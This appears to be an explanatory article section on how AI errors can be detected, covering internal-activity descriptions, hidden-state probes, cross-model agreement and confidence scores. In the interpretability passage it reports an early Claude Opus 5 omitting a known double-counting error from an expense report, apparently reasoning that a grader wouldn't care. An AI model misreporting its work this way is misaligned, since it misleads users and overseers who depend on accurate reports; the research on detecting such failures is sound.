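The card's own test of overconfidence measured whether a model would read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command that could change a system. Claude Opus 5 did better than every earlier Claude model and scored close to the maximum. But a model can do well on this test and still fail to express uncertainty when answering a question. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, Claude Opus 5 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.8, so it must have declined to answer less often.

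### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may show doubt that its answer leaves out. Anthropic used a tool that turns this activity into short descriptions, mostly on an early version of Claude Opus 5. When the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes identified the content as a fabrication. In one expense audit, the model noticed that its total would count a receipt twice and wrote that it would mention this, but its final report gave the total without the warning. The descriptions from that point included the idea that a grader probably wouldn't care, although the task never mentioned a grader. The researchers had selected transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so these cases show that such signs can exist but not how common they are.

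Other researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict errors from a model's internal activity. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to predict the kind of error before the model answered. They asked four open vision-language models questions such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. Answering requires both recognising the insect and knowing its native region.

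The researchers classified failures with a series of tests. A model counted as recognising an insect if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones. If it recognised the insect but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. A right answer then meant that the model had the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. To add failures caused by poor images, they degraded clear photographs with blur, noise and compression until the model no longer recognised the subject.

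The next table reports PR-AUC scores averaged over the four models, on a scale up to 100. The score is higher when a probe ranks the cases it is meant to detect near the top. A random ranking scores roughly the percentage of such cases in the data, so each result should be compared with its own baseline.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Best probe | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or unrecognised subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
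| Degraded image or unfamiliar subject | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer, once recognised | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown fact or fact not recalled | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because only one of the two groups contained artificially damaged images, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the damage. Vo and colleagues warn against applying this result to natural visual failures. The 62.7 is more useful. On that task, a standard confidence score based on the probability of the written answer reached only 30.0, practically the same as random. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about upcoming errors that this score did not capture. But the probe could barely distinguish a missing fact from one the model failed to recall, and these call for different remedies.

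The researchers then used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, such as a repaired image or extra facts, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. GPT-5 supplied the repairs and facts, so its help accounts for much of the gain.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

A warning about a long solution is more useful if it also shows where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in reasoning mode. They stopped each wrong solution at many points, had the model continue several times from each point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They treated a solution as beyond recovery once this success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there.

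This divides failures into three kinds. On some problems, the model had no realistic chance of reaching the right answer even before it wrote anything. Some solutions could still have reached the right answer until a particular step, and others could have reached it throughout but still ended in a wrong one. In Subhnil and colleagues' example, the model starts with a valid approach, makes a sign error, and then builds on the wrong result.

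A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as its length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The classifier therefore did nearly as well as the probe without using the model's internals.

For the larger model, the probe was most often misleading about wrong solutions that the model could no longer rescue. It rated 81% of the solutions ruined by one step as at least 50% likely to be right, and nearly the same share of those that were beyond recovery from the start. The share was 47% for wrong solutions that stayed recoverable. The probe's scores were well calibrated overall, but because most solutions were right, the scores could match the overall accuracy and still miss most of the serious failures.

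Another probe, trained partly on how often the continuations succeeded, tended to do the opposite, giving lower scores to solutions ruined by a single step than to those that stayed recoverable. Internal activity therefore contains information about the kind of failure, but a probe's scores depend heavily on how it was trained.

Finding the step that ruined the answer was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that ignores the content and guesses a step a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning. The rule is reasonable because the ruinous step typically came about 70% to 75% of the way through. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, though an average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the one probe they tested did worse than the rule every time.

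The hidden activity may still contain the location, because the researchers estimated each point's chance of recovery from only 4 to 16 continuations and could have marked the wrong step in many solutions. They could find the step without a probe by running repeated continuations, but they would need to know the right answer to count the successes. This works for studying failures, but it can't help a user with a new problem.

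### When every answer agrees

Agreement is an attractive signal because checking it requires no access to a model's internal activity. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, shows both its value and its main weakness. Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

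Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the paper doesn't explain its 87% average well enough to compare the two. For example, if the average is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%. Some shared errors also came from the questions. Several of the hardest depended on a document the models didn't have or a court ruling issued after their training, and one contained a contradictory answer option.

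A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, as can happen when models make the same mistakes. But the vote was more reliable when it was unanimous. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer, so unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. When the models disagreed, the vote was right only 77% to 79% of the time, and these questions accounted for at least 43 of its 48 errors.

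All 15 models agreed on only about a third of these questions, and running that many models is expensive. Sampling one model repeatedly is cheaper, but agreement among its samples is weaker evidence because they share everything the model has learned. For example, more than half of gpt-oss-20b's solutions to the HMMT problem about logarithms gave the same wrong answer.

The relevance and organisation of an answer are even weaker evidence that it is correct. Manrique and colleagues also collected 11,055 written answers to legal questions and had language models score how directly each addressed the question and how well it matched an expert's answer. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08.

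### Reading a score on a new question

A model's stated confidence can help a user decide which answers to check first, if its higher ratings have gone with better accuracy on similar questions. Whether the stated percentage is accurate needs a separate test. If a user checks 50 high-confidence answers against known results and finds no errors, the true error rate for such answers is probably below 6%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error in 50 about 95% of the time. This applies only to the same model and prompt on similar questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's results on ARC-Challenge would have been a poor guide to its results on TruthfulQA.

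When a self-check is lenient, a rejection can be more informative than a pass. At the average rates in the medical audit, a rejection lowered the chance that an answer was right from about 41% to 31%, while a pass barely changed it. A rejection is therefore a modest reason to look at the image.

Unanimous samples show that a model answers consistently under one prompt. They can rule out an occasional arithmetic slip, but not a false belief or an object that the model overlooks every time. High stated confidence and a passed self-check can't rule these out either, because all three signals can come from the same misreading of the question. None of the three can show that the reasoning behind a right answer is valid.
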